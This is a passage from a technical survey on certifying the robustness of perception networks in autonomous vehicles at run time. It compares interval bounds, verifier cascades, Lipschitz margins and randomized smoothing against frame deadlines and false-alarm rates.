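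The interval result is the closest to driving. Manginas and colleagues trained two networks on dashcam recordings, one to detect red lights and stopped cars and one to choose between braking and accelerating. The check covered both networks and a set of driving rules: brake for a red light or a car in front, and never brake and accelerate at once. It certified a frame if the computed probability of obeying the rules stayed above 50% for every change within the budget. The check took 0.09 seconds, so it would fit between two lidar scans but leave only about 9 ms for everything else. A graphics processor could probably run it much faster, since it needs roughly the same arithmetic as two ordinary passes through the networks.

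The difficulty is how little the certificates cover. The table shows the share of test frames that passed at each L-infinity budget.

| Budget | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames certified | 96.82% | 92.68% | 82.64% | 6.21% | 0% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest of these budgets is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. The check therefore failed on every frame at a budget smaller than any change the camera could record. The two networks had accuracies of 97.2% and 96.3%, so most of these failures would be false alarms. Manginas and colleagues used ordinary training and expect certified training to allow much larger budgets. Until someone shows this on driving frames, the result shows that interval arithmetic is fast but not that it gives useful certificates.

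### Cascades of checks

A cascade tries to combine the speed of a loose check with the precision of an exact one. Mangal and Păsăreanu (2022), in *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-time Certification of Local Robustness*, propose three steps for each input:

1. An over-approximate check, such as bound propagation, considers more behavior than the network can actually show. If it finds no change of answer, the input is robust.
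2. If this check fails, an under-approximate check looks at only part of the network's behavior. It might, for example, run a fast attack. If it finds a change within the budget that alters the answer, the alarm is justified.
3. If neither check settles the matter, an exact solver decides.

They include the solver because a fallback is highly undesirable in an autonomous system, and an exact answer prevents alarms caused only by loose bounds. They report that the cascade rarely needed the exact check in two case studies.

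*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) runs incomplete verifiers from fastest to slowest and stops at the first success. Stopping early is safe because a certificate from any sound verifier is enough. The faster verifier uses linear programming, which replaces each ReLU with linear constraints. The slower one uses semidefinite programming, which also constrains products of the neurons' values and usually gives tighter bounds.

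They tested the cascade on two MNIST networks with 500 hidden neurons each, using a six-core processor and L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.1. The slower verifier alone took an average of 329 minutes per picture and certified 88% of the pictures on both networks. The faster one certified 42% on the first network and 82% on the second, which had been trained with a method designed for linear bounds. The cascade also certified 88% on both, but took an average of 191 minutes per picture on the first network and 59 on the second. Adding the slower verifier's constraints in stages and skipping those that made little difference reduced the averages to 111 and 35 minutes.

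A cascade can also certify more inputs than any single verifier in it. In another test by Maleki and colleagues, the slower verifier certified 22% of the pictures and the cascade certified 36%, because the slower verifier sometimes failed to converge on inputs that the faster one could certify.

The unit of these times may be wrong. The paper reports the averages in minutes, but a more detailed table for one picture gives about 35 seconds per rival class where the text gives about 35 minutes. If seconds are correct, the fastest average is still about 35 seconds, a thousand times longer than the interval between camera frames. Maleki and colleagues chose their verifiers to study how training affects certification, so a cascade of faster verifiers would do better.

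### Average time and the deadline for one frame

An average says little about whether a check will finish on time. If the cheap verifier takes T₁ and certifies a share s of the inputs, and the expensive one takes T₂, the average time of the cascade is

T₁ + (1 − s)·T₂.

Maleki and colleagues' averages fit this formula with T₁ left out. On the first network, (1 − 0.42) × 329 minutes is 191 minutes, and on the second, (1 − 0.82) × 329 minutes is 59 minutes. This suggests that they calculated the savings from the averages instead of timing the whole cascade. The formula also assumes that inputs that reach the slow verifier take no longer to verify than others, although they may be harder.

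An input that needs both verifiers takes T₁ + T₂, longer than the slower verifier alone. On the second network, the cascade cut the average time by 82%, but 18% of the pictures still needed the full semidefinite check. The standard deviation of that check's running time was 75 minutes, so some pictures took much longer than average.

Tobler and colleagues' MNIST results show that even rare exact checks could overwhelm a vehicle's computer. In a cascade, the 1.72% of digits with neither a proof nor a counterexample would go to the exact solver. If camera frames behaved the same way, a 30 Hz camera would send the solver a frame about every two seconds. At 11 seconds per frame, the solver would need almost six seconds of computing for every second of driving, so its backlog would keep growing. The 11 seconds come from a different network and norm, so this is only an illustration.

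If the solver has not finished by the deadline, the vehicle would have to stop it and treat the missing result as an alarm. A time limit makes a complete certifier incomplete, so Mangal and Păsăreanu's protection against unnecessary alarms holds only for inputs on which the solver finishes in time.

The time needed for interval propagation and Lipschitz margins is much more predictable. Manginas and colleagues computed the intervals for their driving frames in 0.091 or 0.092 seconds at every budget. But when they used an exact solver to combine the networks' answers about several digits, the time depended strongly on the budget. At a budget of 0.01, the solver could not finish a single sum of five digits within 72 hours. Tobler and colleagues' check needs only a few comparisons and multiplications, whatever the frame shows.

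### Proving the certifier itself correct

A fast check is dangerous if its stored constants are too small. Tobler and colleagues used Dafny to prove that the stored constants in their code are upper limits on how fast the score gaps can change. They also used it to prove that, if those limits are valid, the program certifies a list of scores only if every input that produces those scores is robust at the chosen budget.

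The first proof required a different algorithm from the one in the GloRo software, which estimates operator norms by power iteration. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the layer's weights and measures how much the vector stretches. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so if the program stops early or starts from an unlucky vector, the resulting Lipschitz constant is too small and the certifier can issue false certificates.

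Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly multiplies the weight matrix by its own transpose, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then undoes the growth by taking further square roots. Consider a layer that doubles one number and leaves another unchanged, so that its operator norm is exactly 2. Starting from the vector (1, 1), the two methods give these estimates:

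| Iterations | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

After two iterations both estimates are close, but only the Gram estimate is safe to use in a certificate.

Rounding can also produce an unsafe Lipschitz constant. Tobler and colleagues built a tiny network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, close to the smallest values that standard 32-bit numbers can represent at full precision. For this network, the GloRo software computed a constant of zero and certified every answer at every budget. Tobler and colleagues' own certifier calculates with exact fractions. To keep the fractions short, it cuts intermediate results to 16 decimal places and adds a proven limit on the resulting error. It also rounds square roots upward.

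These precautions add little computation at run time because the heavy calculation happens only once. On a laptop, it took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. The verified certifier certified 95.74% of the MNIST digits, compared with 95.76% for the GloRo software on the same network. For CIFAR-10, the difference was 0.30 percentage points. The proof assumes a few standard mathematical results, such as the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, but this is a minor weakness.

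A more serious problem is that the proof ignores rounding inside the perception network. Engineers could fix this if they could prove that rounding never changes any score by more than some amount ρ. The computed gap between two classes' scores would then be wrong by at most 2ρ on the received frame and at most 2ρ on any altered frame, so the certifier would have to require a gap larger than εL + 4ρ instead of εL. Tobler and colleagues leave the proof of such a limit to future work. Their certifier also does not yet handle convolutional layers or the constant terms that most networks add to each neuron, so it could not check an ordinary vehicle network.

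### Moving the proof offline

A Lipschitz certifier does most of the proof offline by computing L, a bound on how fast the margin can change as the input changes. If L = 8 and the perturbation budget is 0.1, every input with a margin above 0.8 is robust, including inputs that nobody has seen. While driving, the vehicle only has to compare each frame's margin with this threshold.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2024) use mixed-integer programming to look for a similar threshold. According to Tobler and colleagues, the method tests how robust a class is to a chosen type of input change, relative to the network's confidence in that class. Because it analyzes the network's behavior instead of multiplying norms, it could justify a lower threshold and therefore fewer alarms. But the analysis becomes much harder as the network grows. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's CIFAR-10 network had fewer than 700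 neurons, judging by Tobler and colleagues' comparison.

A network that outputs a number, such as the distance to the car ahead, has no decision boundary, so it can be robust everywhere, meaning that a small change to any input moves the output by no more than a fixed amount. Wang and colleagues compute such a limit using two copies of the network. One receives an arbitrary input, the other receives an altered version of it, and a solver searches for the largest difference between their outputs. To save time, the method links each neuron to its counterpart in the other copy, analyzes a few layers at a time, and replaces most on/off choices with linear bounds.

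Exact methods quickly fail at this task because they have to consider all inputs at once. The table gives times on a four-core desktop processor for networks that predict a car's fuel consumption from a few measurements.

| Hidden neurons | 8 | 12 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex (SMT) | 2 s | 130 s | 8 h | over 24 h | over 24 h |
| Mixed-integer programming | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.8 s | 74 s | over 24 h |
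| Wang and colleagues | 0.3 s | 0.4 s | 1 s | 5 s | 50 s |

Where exact results existed, Wang and colleagues' limits were 13% to 40% too high. Computing the limit for their largest network, which read MNIST digits and had 5,824 hidden neurons, took 3.5 hours. That limit was up to about three times the largest change that an attack could find.

Wang and colleagues then applied the method to a simulated car following another car. Every 100 ms, a five-layer network estimated the distance from a camera image of 24 by 48 pixels, and a controller used the estimate to set the acceleration. Separate calculations showed that the car would stay within its safe range of distances and speeds if the estimate was never wrong by more than 0.14. The network's largest error on the data was 0.0730, and the proof showed that changing every pixel value by up to 2/255 could shift the estimate by at most 0.0568.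 The sum, 0.1298, is just below the limit, so they conclude that the car is safe under such changes.

In more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with attacks of that size, the error stayed within 0.14. With changes of 10/255, about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

This result is more useful than a certificate for a label because it concerns the vehicle's motion and needs no computation between frames. But one of the two error terms, 0.0730, is not proven. It is the largest error on a set of recorded images, and a new image with an error above about 0.083 would invalidate the argument. The proof also covers only images whose pixel values stay within limits set for this one simulated scene. An offline proof never raises an alarm, and it does not cover a truck that looks unlike anything in that scene.

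### Networks the size of a detector

A vehicle's detector is far larger than any of these networks. YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, takes 640 by 640 pixels in three colors as input, or about 1.2 million numbers. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* that even basic bound propagation could need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory for such a network. Cohen and colleagues and Elboher and colleagues built tools for verifying detectors in 2024, but these handle only networks with two or three convolutional layers followed by two or three fully connected ones.

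The 2024 tools leave out the detector's final stage, non-maximum suppression. YOLO first proposes many overlapping boxes, and this stage then keeps the box with the highest confidence and removes others of the same class that overlap it too much. A small change to the frame can alter which box survives, so limits on individual boxes do not show that the detector will still report the object.

Liu, Chi and colleagues include it. They call an object safe if at least one surviving box has the right class and overlaps the true box sufficiently. They measure overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, with a threshold of 0.5 or 0.7. This definition suits offline tests, where the true box is known. On the road, a check could only compare the surviving boxes with those the detector had reported for the received frame, so it would not cover a pedestrian the detector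 had missed.

Lipschitz margins would avoid the memory problem during driving because the check needs only the network's scores. But engineers would first have to train an accurate detector with small enough Lipschitz constants, which is difficult even for small images. In the best CIFAR-10 result that Tobler and colleagues cite, 78.1% of images were both classified correctly and certified against perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.141.

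For the complete detector, Liu, Chi and colleagues derive a statistical guarantee instead of a deterministic proof. They run the network on thousands of randomly altered copies of a frame. The guarantee puts an upper bound on how often random changes make an object disappear, but a rare change could still do so.

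## Whether random sampling can meet the same deadline

Randomized smoothing also uses randomly altered copies of a frame, but its certificate covers every change within a radius, unlike the guarantee for the YOLO pipeline. It does not depend on the network's design, so engineers can apply it to networks far too large for an exact solver. However, each frame needs many passes through the network instead of one.

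### From votes to a radius

Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Make n copies of the frame and add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the network on every copy and count each answer as one vote.
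3. Compute a lower confidence limit p on the share of votes that the winning class would get from infinitely many copies. The limit may be too high with a probability of at most α, which most researchers set to 0.001.
4. If p is above one half, return the winning class and the L2 radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so a share of 50% gives 0 and 84% gives about 1.

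The linear classifier from the first section shows where the formula comes from. Its frame lay 0.4 from the boundary. With σ = 0.25, a noisy copy crosses the boundary only if the noise in that direction exceeds 0.4, or 1.6 standard deviations. About 94.5% of copies therefore keep the label "obstacle", and σ·Φ⁻¹(0.945) is 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4, the true radius. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that, under a shift of a given size, no classifier can lose more votes than a linear one that starts with the same share, so the formula never overstates the radius for any network.

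In practice the share is an estimate. If the classifier labels 945 of 1,000 copies "obstacle", the lower limit on the share is about 0.919 and the certified radius is about 0.35, which passes a check at a budget of 0.3. If it labels 95 of 100 copies "obstacle", the lower limit is only about 0.84 and the radius is 0.25, so the same frame raises an alarm. Sampling too few copies can therefore cause alarms, as real boundaries and loose bounds do.

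The certificate applies to the majority vote, which researchers call the smoothed classifier. It doesn't cover the network's answer to the original frame, which can differ. If a vehicle plans with that answer and uses the votes only as a check, it is acting on an uncertified answer. The vehicle has to plan with the majority vote instead, and engineers usually have to train the network on noisy images so that it can still classify the noisy copies correctly.

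### How many copies fit between two frames

The number of copies limits the radius even if every copy gets the same answer. If the true share is p, the chance that all n copies agree is pⁿ. When they all agree, the lower limit on p is the value at which this chance equals α. Voráček (2024) notes in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that the lower limit can therefore never exceed α^(1/n). With α = 0.001, proving a majority takes at least ten copies.

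The table gives this ceiling for several sample sizes. The CIFAR-10 times are scaled down from a measurement reported in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022), where 100,000 copies took 9.82 seconds in batches of 1,000 on a Tesla V100 graphics processor. The ImageNet times are scaled down from the 110 seconds per picture that *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites for an RTX 2080 Ti.

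| Copies | Highest provable share | Largest radius | Time, CIFAR-10 | Time, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70.8% | 0.55σ | 0.002 s | 0.02 s |
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.5σ | 0.01 s | 0.11 s |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 2.5σ | 0.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 3.2σ | 1 s | 11 s |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 3.8σ | 10 s | 110 s |

Processing a thousand copies of a CIFAR-10 image would take the full 100 ms between two lidar scans. For ImageNet, about 30 copies can be processed in the 33 ms between camera frames, enough for a radius of at most 0.8σ. Both processors date from 2018 or earlier, and newer ones are faster. But a high-definition frame contains about forty times as many numbers as a typical ImageNet input. If computing time grew in proportion, the older processor would need about 45 ms to process one copy of the frame.

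Batching helps because a graphics processor can handle many small pictures at once. It stops helping once the processor is fully occupied, and a single large frame can be enough to do that. A vehicle's perception network is likely to use much of the computing power for its one ordinary pass, which leaves little for even twenty copies.

The radius is proportional to the noise level σ, but more noise also obscures the image, which limits the gain. In Seferis and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 copies, doubling σ from 0.25 to 0.5 raised the average radius from 0.385 to 0.501, but doubling it again raised the average only to 0.513.

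### Invalid certificates over an hour of driving

An error rate of 0.001 applies to each frame separately. At 10 frames a second, a vehicle checks 36,000 frames an hour, so the rate allows up to 36 invalid certificates an hour on average. At 30 frames a second, it allows up to 108.

The actual number would probably be much lower, because the confidence limit is usually cautious and only a frame whose true radius is below the budget can receive an invalid certificate. An invalid certificate means that some change within the budget could alter the majority vote, but the answer may still be correct.

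A much stricter error rate requires relatively few extra copies. Suppose engineers want at most one invalid certificate per 1,000 hours in expectation. At 10 frames a second, α must then fall from 0.001 to about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸. When all copies agree, the number needed for a given radius grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so proving a radius of 1.5σ would take about 250 copies instead of 100. With the number fixed at 100, the largest provable radius would fall from 1.5σ to 1.0σ. A vehicle that can process a useful number of copies in time can probably also meet a strict error rate.

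The running time also depends on whether the vehicle stores the noise or generates it for each frame. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* proposes a version of the method that stays sound despite rounding. This version took 10.47 seconds per picture with stored noise, about as long as the standard method, but 31.7 seconds with new noise for each picture. Stored noise does not change the expected number of invalid certificates, but it could make them occur in clusters, since noise that gives a misleading vote on one frame will probably do the same on the next, nearly identical one.

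### Using fewer copies

Seferis had already considered real-time use in a 2023 workshop paper with Burton and Kollias, *Randomized Smoothing (Almost) in Real Time?* According to Voráček, it observed that a few samples are enough for a non-trivial certificate. Seferis and colleagues then worked out how much of the radius is lost. The lower limit is roughly

p − z·√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is now the true share and z is about 3.1 for α = 0.001. The loss shrinks with the square root of n, so most of the gain comes from the early copies. For a true share of 95%, this formula gives a radius of about 1.2σ with 100 copies, 1.5σ with 1,000 and 1.6σ with 10,000.

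Seferis and colleagues averaged the radii over every 20th CIFAR-10 test image and every 100th ImageNet image, using networks that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published. The table shows the results for σ = 0.5.

| Copies | 25 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.119 | 0.276 | 0.354 | 0.430 | 0.501 |
| ImageNet | 0.148 | 0.326 | 0.414 | 0.602 | 0.734 |

They write in their summary that using one or two orders of magnitude fewer samples commonly reduces the radius by about 20%. Their measurements support this for one order of magnitude but not two. Cutting the number of samples from 10,000 to 1,000 reduced the radius by 13% to 19% on CIFAR-10 and 18% to 30% on ImageNet, depending on the noise level. With 100 samples, the radius shrank by about half on both datasets.

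For an online check, the number of frames that fall below the budget matters more than the average radius. Seferis and colleagues show that, if the true shares are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, using n copies instead of unlimited sampling lowers the fraction of pictures that are both correct and certified at a given budget by at most z/√n. That is about 10 percentage points for 1,000 copies and 31 for 100. The measured drops were smaller because most pictures had shares close to 100%, but every certificate lost on a correct answer becomes a false alarm.

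The radii are also small for large images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, raising every value in a typical ImageNet input by one 8-bit step produces a change with an L2 norm of about 1.5, which is twice the average radius that 10,000 copies could certify at σ = 0.5.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Using a fixed number of copies wastes computation on easy frames, where nearly every copy gets the same label and a few dozen may be enough. But an engineer can't keep checking the ordinary confidence limit and stop when it looks good enough, because each check adds another chance of error. The vehicle also can't draw more copies after an inconclusive test, because that test has already used up the permitted error α.

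Voráček solves this with confidence sequences, which provide a new interval after every sample. With probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals contain the true share at once, so the vehicle can stop sampling at any time. One construction computes an ordinary interval only when the number of samples reaches 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and divides α among these intervals.

The other construction uses a series of imaginary bets on the next vote. For each possible share p, it sets odds that would be fair if p were the true value. At fair odds, a gambler who starts with one coin has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of ever holding 1,000 coins. If the gambler reaches 1,000 coins, the odds were probably not fair, and the method rules out that value of p. The interval contains all the values that remain.

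Voráček tested both methods on CIFAR-10 by checking whether each picture was robust at a given L2 budget. The comparison method, by Horváth and colleagues, tries up to four fixed sample sizes in turn. The table gives the average number of copies and time.

| Budget | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps (Horváth and colleagues) | 1,976 (0.13 s) | 3,593 (0.23 s) | 4,623 (0.30 s) |
| Repeated intervals | 635 (0.05 s) | 2,557 (0.19 s) | 2,670 (0.21 s) |
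| Betting | 531 (0.05 s) | 2,169 (0.17 s) | 2,130 (0.17 s) |

The betting method used about 530 copies at the smallest budget, where standard practice would use 100,000. It took 0.05 seconds on average, which would fit between two lidar scans but not between two camera frames. That time applies only to pictures of 32 by 32 pixels.

As with cascades, the average does not show how long difficult frames take. With σ = 1 and a budget of 0.5, the true share must exceed 69%. To confirm this, an ideal test would need about 33 copies on average if the share is 95%, but about 8,500 if it is 71%. A frame close to the budget would therefore reach the deadline without a verdict and raise an alarm. The interval computed by then would still be valid, whereas an interrupted exact solver may produce no usable result.

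The saving also depends on asking a yes-or-no question. Park and colleagues modified two adaptive methods, one based on Voráček's work, to estimate the radius itself to within about 1%. On CIFAR-10, these methods still used averages of 5,883 and 7,281 copies out of a maximum of 10,000.

### One pass instead of thousands

Park and colleagues try to avoid sampling on the road altogether. Their method, RRISE, trains a second network, called a surrogate, to predict how the vote would turn out:

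1. Before deployment, classify up to 10,000 noisy copies of each training picture and record the share of votes for each class.
2. Train the surrogate to predict these shares from the undisturbed picture. It starts as a copy of the original network, and in the main experiments only its last layer changes.
3. Take a separate set of calibration pictures and sample noisy copies of each one. Subtract the lower confidence limit on the actual share from the share that the surrogate predicted for the same class.
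4. Choose a correction δ large enough to cover these differences for nearly all calibration pictures.
5. In operation, run the surrogate once, subtract δ from its highest predicted share, and put the result into the radius formula.

For example, if the surrogate predicts a share of 97% and δ is 0.04, the corrected share is 93%. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is 0.37. The system also uses the surrogate's answer as its own, so the check adds almost no computing time.

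Park and colleagues compared RRISE with ordinary sampling of 10,000 copies on four datasets of small images. The table shows the percentage of test images that were both correctly classified and certified at a radius above zero, which requires only a provable majority.

| Data | RRISE | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 87.44 | 87.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.26 | 70.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.91 | 34.75 |
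| Tiny ImageNet | 27.43 | 27.98 |

The preparation took as much computing as ordinary sampling on 50,000 to 100,000 pictures. A vehicle that checks 10 frames a second would save that much computing in less than three hours.

RRISE is faster, but its guarantee is much weaker. With ordinary sampling, the only source of chance is the noise added to the current frame, so the 99.9% confidence holds for every frame, however strange, including one that an attacker has chosen. RRISE adds no noise to the current frame, so it has no direct evidence about how the vote would go. It relies instead on sampling done earlier on calibration pictures.

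Park and colleagues choose δ by conformal prediction, so the guarantee again holds only on average over inputs from the same source as the calibration pictures. For such inputs, the corrected share is a valid lower limit with probability at least 1 − β − γ, where β is the error allowed in sampling the calibration pictures and γ is the share of those pictures that δ may fail to cover. The failures could all occur on one kind of frame, such as night scenes with pedestrians, without violating the guarantee.

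Park and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the data can break the guarantee, and they suggest monitoring or recalibration. They do not discuss frames that an attacker has altered. Such a frame isn't a random draw from the calibration source, and the surrogate is an ordinary network that the attacker might fool into predicting too high a share. The certificate is therefore least dependable against deliberate changes, which certification is meant to rule out.

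The error rate in the main comparison is also far too high for a vehicle. Park and colleagues allowed a total failure probability of 0.25 for both RRISE and sampling. At 10 frames a second, that permits up to 9,000 invalid certificates an hour. If only a third of the frames received certificates, up to three quarters of those certificates could be invalid without breaking the guarantee.

Stricter levels are possible, and Park and colleagues also tested totals down to 0.01, but the work required grows much faster than for sampling. The method needs at least about 1/γ calibration pictures to set γ. Limiting invalid certificates to one per 1,000 hours would take about 36 million pictures, each with its own set of noisy copies. RRISE could still give a fast warning of error, but it does not replace a certificate for the current frame.

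### Labeling every pixel

A vehicle's network usually outputs more than one label. For example, semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) extended smoothing to this task and tested it on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes photographed from a car.

One set of noisy copies can serve all the pixels, since each pass labels the whole picture. But if a certificate has to cover every label at once, a single unstable pixel, such as one on the edge of a car, would make it fail. Each pixel also needs its own statistical test, so the chances of error add up. A Cityscapes picture has about 2.1 million pixels, so an error rate of 0.001 for each would permit about 2,100 mistakes per frame.

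Fischer and colleagues let the system abstain on individual pixels. A pixel keeps its label only if the test shows that the winning class has a true share above a threshold, such as 75%, and all the remaining labels share one radius. At 75%, the radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.67σ. The simplest correction keeps the chance of any mistake in the frame below 0.001 by dividing 0.001 by the number of pixels. With 100 copies, 98 must then agree on a pixel, compared with 89 without the correction. Fischer and colleagues use Holm's correction, which is somewhat less demanding because it relaxes the requirement step by step as pixels pass.

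They tested 100 Cityscapes pictures with σ = 0.25, running 100 copies of each picture, plus 10 to choose each pixel's class. The scale in the table is the size at which the network processed each picture.

| Scale | Correct pixels, ordinary network | Correct pixels, certified | Pixels without a label | One ordinary pass | Certified result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 97% | 88% | 11% | 0.52 s | 93 s |
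| Half | 96% | 88% | 6% | 0.39 s | 76 s |
| Quarter | 93% | 84% | 7% | 0.38 s | 70 s |

The experiment is unusually close to driving because it uses real street scenes at nearly the resolution of a vehicle's camera. It shows that smoothing is far from meeting the deadline, since a vehicle at 100 km/h would travel about 2.6 kilometers before the full-scale result arrived. The statistical tests took roughly 30 seconds, which better software could probably shorten. The remaining 63 seconds are slightly more than 110 times as long as an ordinary pass, so batching evidently saved no time on images of this size.

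The certified radius was 0.17 in L2 for the whole frame. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this covers a change of one 8-bit step in fewer than 2,000 of the frame's 6.3 million pixel values. Training with noise caused much of the loss of accuracy. Even without certification, the noise-trained network labeled only 91% of pixels correctly in a single full-scale pass.

Fischer and colleagues also labeled the parts of three-dimensional objects represented by 2,048 points each, a much simpler input than a lidar scan. Certification with 1,000 copies took 54 seconds. Using point positions alone and σ = 0.25, the certified method labeled 62% of points correctly and abstained on 32%. A single ordinary pass labeled 81% correctly in 0.57 seconds.

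### Boxes from a camera and a lidar

A detector outputs box coordinates, which are numbers and so can't be decided by majority vote. Median smoothing instead runs the detector on noisy copies of the frame and takes the median of each coordinate. A disturbance can shift this median by only a limited number of percentiles. If the disturbance's L2 size is half of σ, the new median must lie between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original results. The certifier estimates these two percentiles by sampling and uses them as limits on the coordinate.

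Huang, Chu and colleagues (2025) applied this in *COMMIT* to detectors that combine a camera with a lidar. They add separate noise to the two inputs and certify against physical changes, such as a rotation of the car ahead or a change in its distance. Because a rotation alters many pixels and points at once, they divide the range of angles into small steps, sample at each step and allow for the changes in between. This relies on an assumption about how the inputs vary within a step, which they checked by experiment.

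They tested five detectors on 62 scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, with camera images of only 64 by 87 pixels. The table shows the percentage of scenes certified at 95% confidence for every rotation of up to 30 degrees either way. "Detected" means that the detector always reports the car with a confidence of at least 0.8. "Located" means that its box always overlaps the true box by at least half, measured as for YOLO but by volume.

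| Detector | Sensors | Detected | Located |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 75.81% | 0% |
| SECOND | lidar | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | both | 50.00% | 53.23% |
| FocalsConv | both | 100% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | both | 99.71% | 0% |

Combining sensors helped, but how a detector combined them mattered at least as much. FocalsConv was certified to detect the car at every angle, but not to locate it at any. When the distance varied between 10 and 15 meters instead, FocalsConv received no certificates, while CLOCs was certified to detect the car in 61% of scenes and to locate it in 48%.

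Huang and colleagues do not report a processing time per frame. Their rotation test ran the detector 600,000 times per scene, on 1,000 noisy copies at each of 600 steps. At 50 ms per run, that would take more than eight hours. They expect certification before deployment and describe the smoothed detector as efficient afterwards, but computing a median still requires running the detector many times per frame.

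Faster hardware alone would not make this method an online check. It requires the data both sensors would record if the car ahead were rotated, which a simulator can compute but a vehicle on the road can't observe. Like the YOLO guarantee, it also requires the true box. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) applies smoothing to the stage after detection, where a network predicts how other road users will move.

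## How often the check would raise a false alarm

A certifier can meet its deadline on every frame and still be useless if it keeps raising alarms on frames the network has classified correctly. Each false alarm triggers the fallback, and unneeded braking can cause harm. The false-alarm rate depends on how close correctly classified frames lie to a decision boundary and on how tightly the certifier can bound that distance.

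### Real boundaries and loose bounds

If "obstacle" is the correct answer, the tiny network used to compare certifiers shows both causes of false alarms. At a budget of 0.1, only interval propagation raised an alarm, so its loose bound was the cause. At 0.3, the exact solver raised one too, because a change within that budget can alter the network's answer. Both alarms are false, but more computation would remove only the one at 0.1.

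An exact check, such as the last step in *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-time Certification of Local Robustness*, therefore eliminates only the false alarms caused by loose bounds. A correct answer close to a boundary isn't robust, so it still triggers the fallback.

Ordinary networks have decision boundaries very close to correctly classified pictures. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots the margin around one CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary network's margin is 10.2 at the picture and falls to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same picture. At a budget of 0.141, even a perfect certifier would raise an alarm for the ordinary network.

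Running attacks as well as a certifier can separate the two causes. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports results from both for networks trained to be easy to verify. A successful attack reveals a real boundary, as in Tobler and colleagues' MNIST test. Cases with neither a counterexample nor a proof are undecided, though the likely cause is a loose bound or a lack of time. The table gives percentages of all pictures, except in the last column, and the budgets are in L-infinity.

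| Data and budget | Correct | Real boundary | Undecided | Share of correct answers not certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.7% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85 | 4.21 | 0.66 | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21 | 10.82 | 3.31 | 17.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69 | 17.00 | 0.85 | 33.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06 | 8.92 | 2.95 | 29.6% |

At least three quarters of the false alarms in every row come from a real boundary, so a better certifier would remove at most a quarter of them. Melis and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network only on adversarial examples, without certified training. It classified 88.67% of pictures correctly, and 72.41% survived the attacks at 2/255, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds. Most of that network's false alarms would therefore come from the certifier.

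A vehicle can't wait 1,000 seconds, so its certifier would leave more cases undecided than the table shows. Allowing for rounding loosens the bounds further. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) presents a certifier that accounts for rounding inside the network, which Tobler and colleagues had left to future work. It still takes only milliseconds per input, and accounting for rounding reduces its certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10. GPUPoly lost most of its certified accuracy on three of five networks when it allowed for 32-bit rounding. At 16-bit precision, the new certifier's results were vacuous.

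### Alarms per hour

Correct answers far outnumber wrong ones on the road, so even a check that rarely flags a correct answer can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the network errs on 1% of frames, and the check flags 75% of wrong answers and 11% of correct ones. Those two rates come from Franco and colleagues' tests on small traffic-sign networks, so they serve only as an illustration. At 10 frames a second, an hour of driving would look like this:

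| Network's answer | Frames | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 360 | 270 | 90 |
| Correct | 35,640 | 3,920 | 31,720 |
| Total | 36,000 | 4,190 | 31,810 |

The check raises an alarm on about 11.6% of frames, or more than once a second on average. Only about 6% of these alarms point to a real error.

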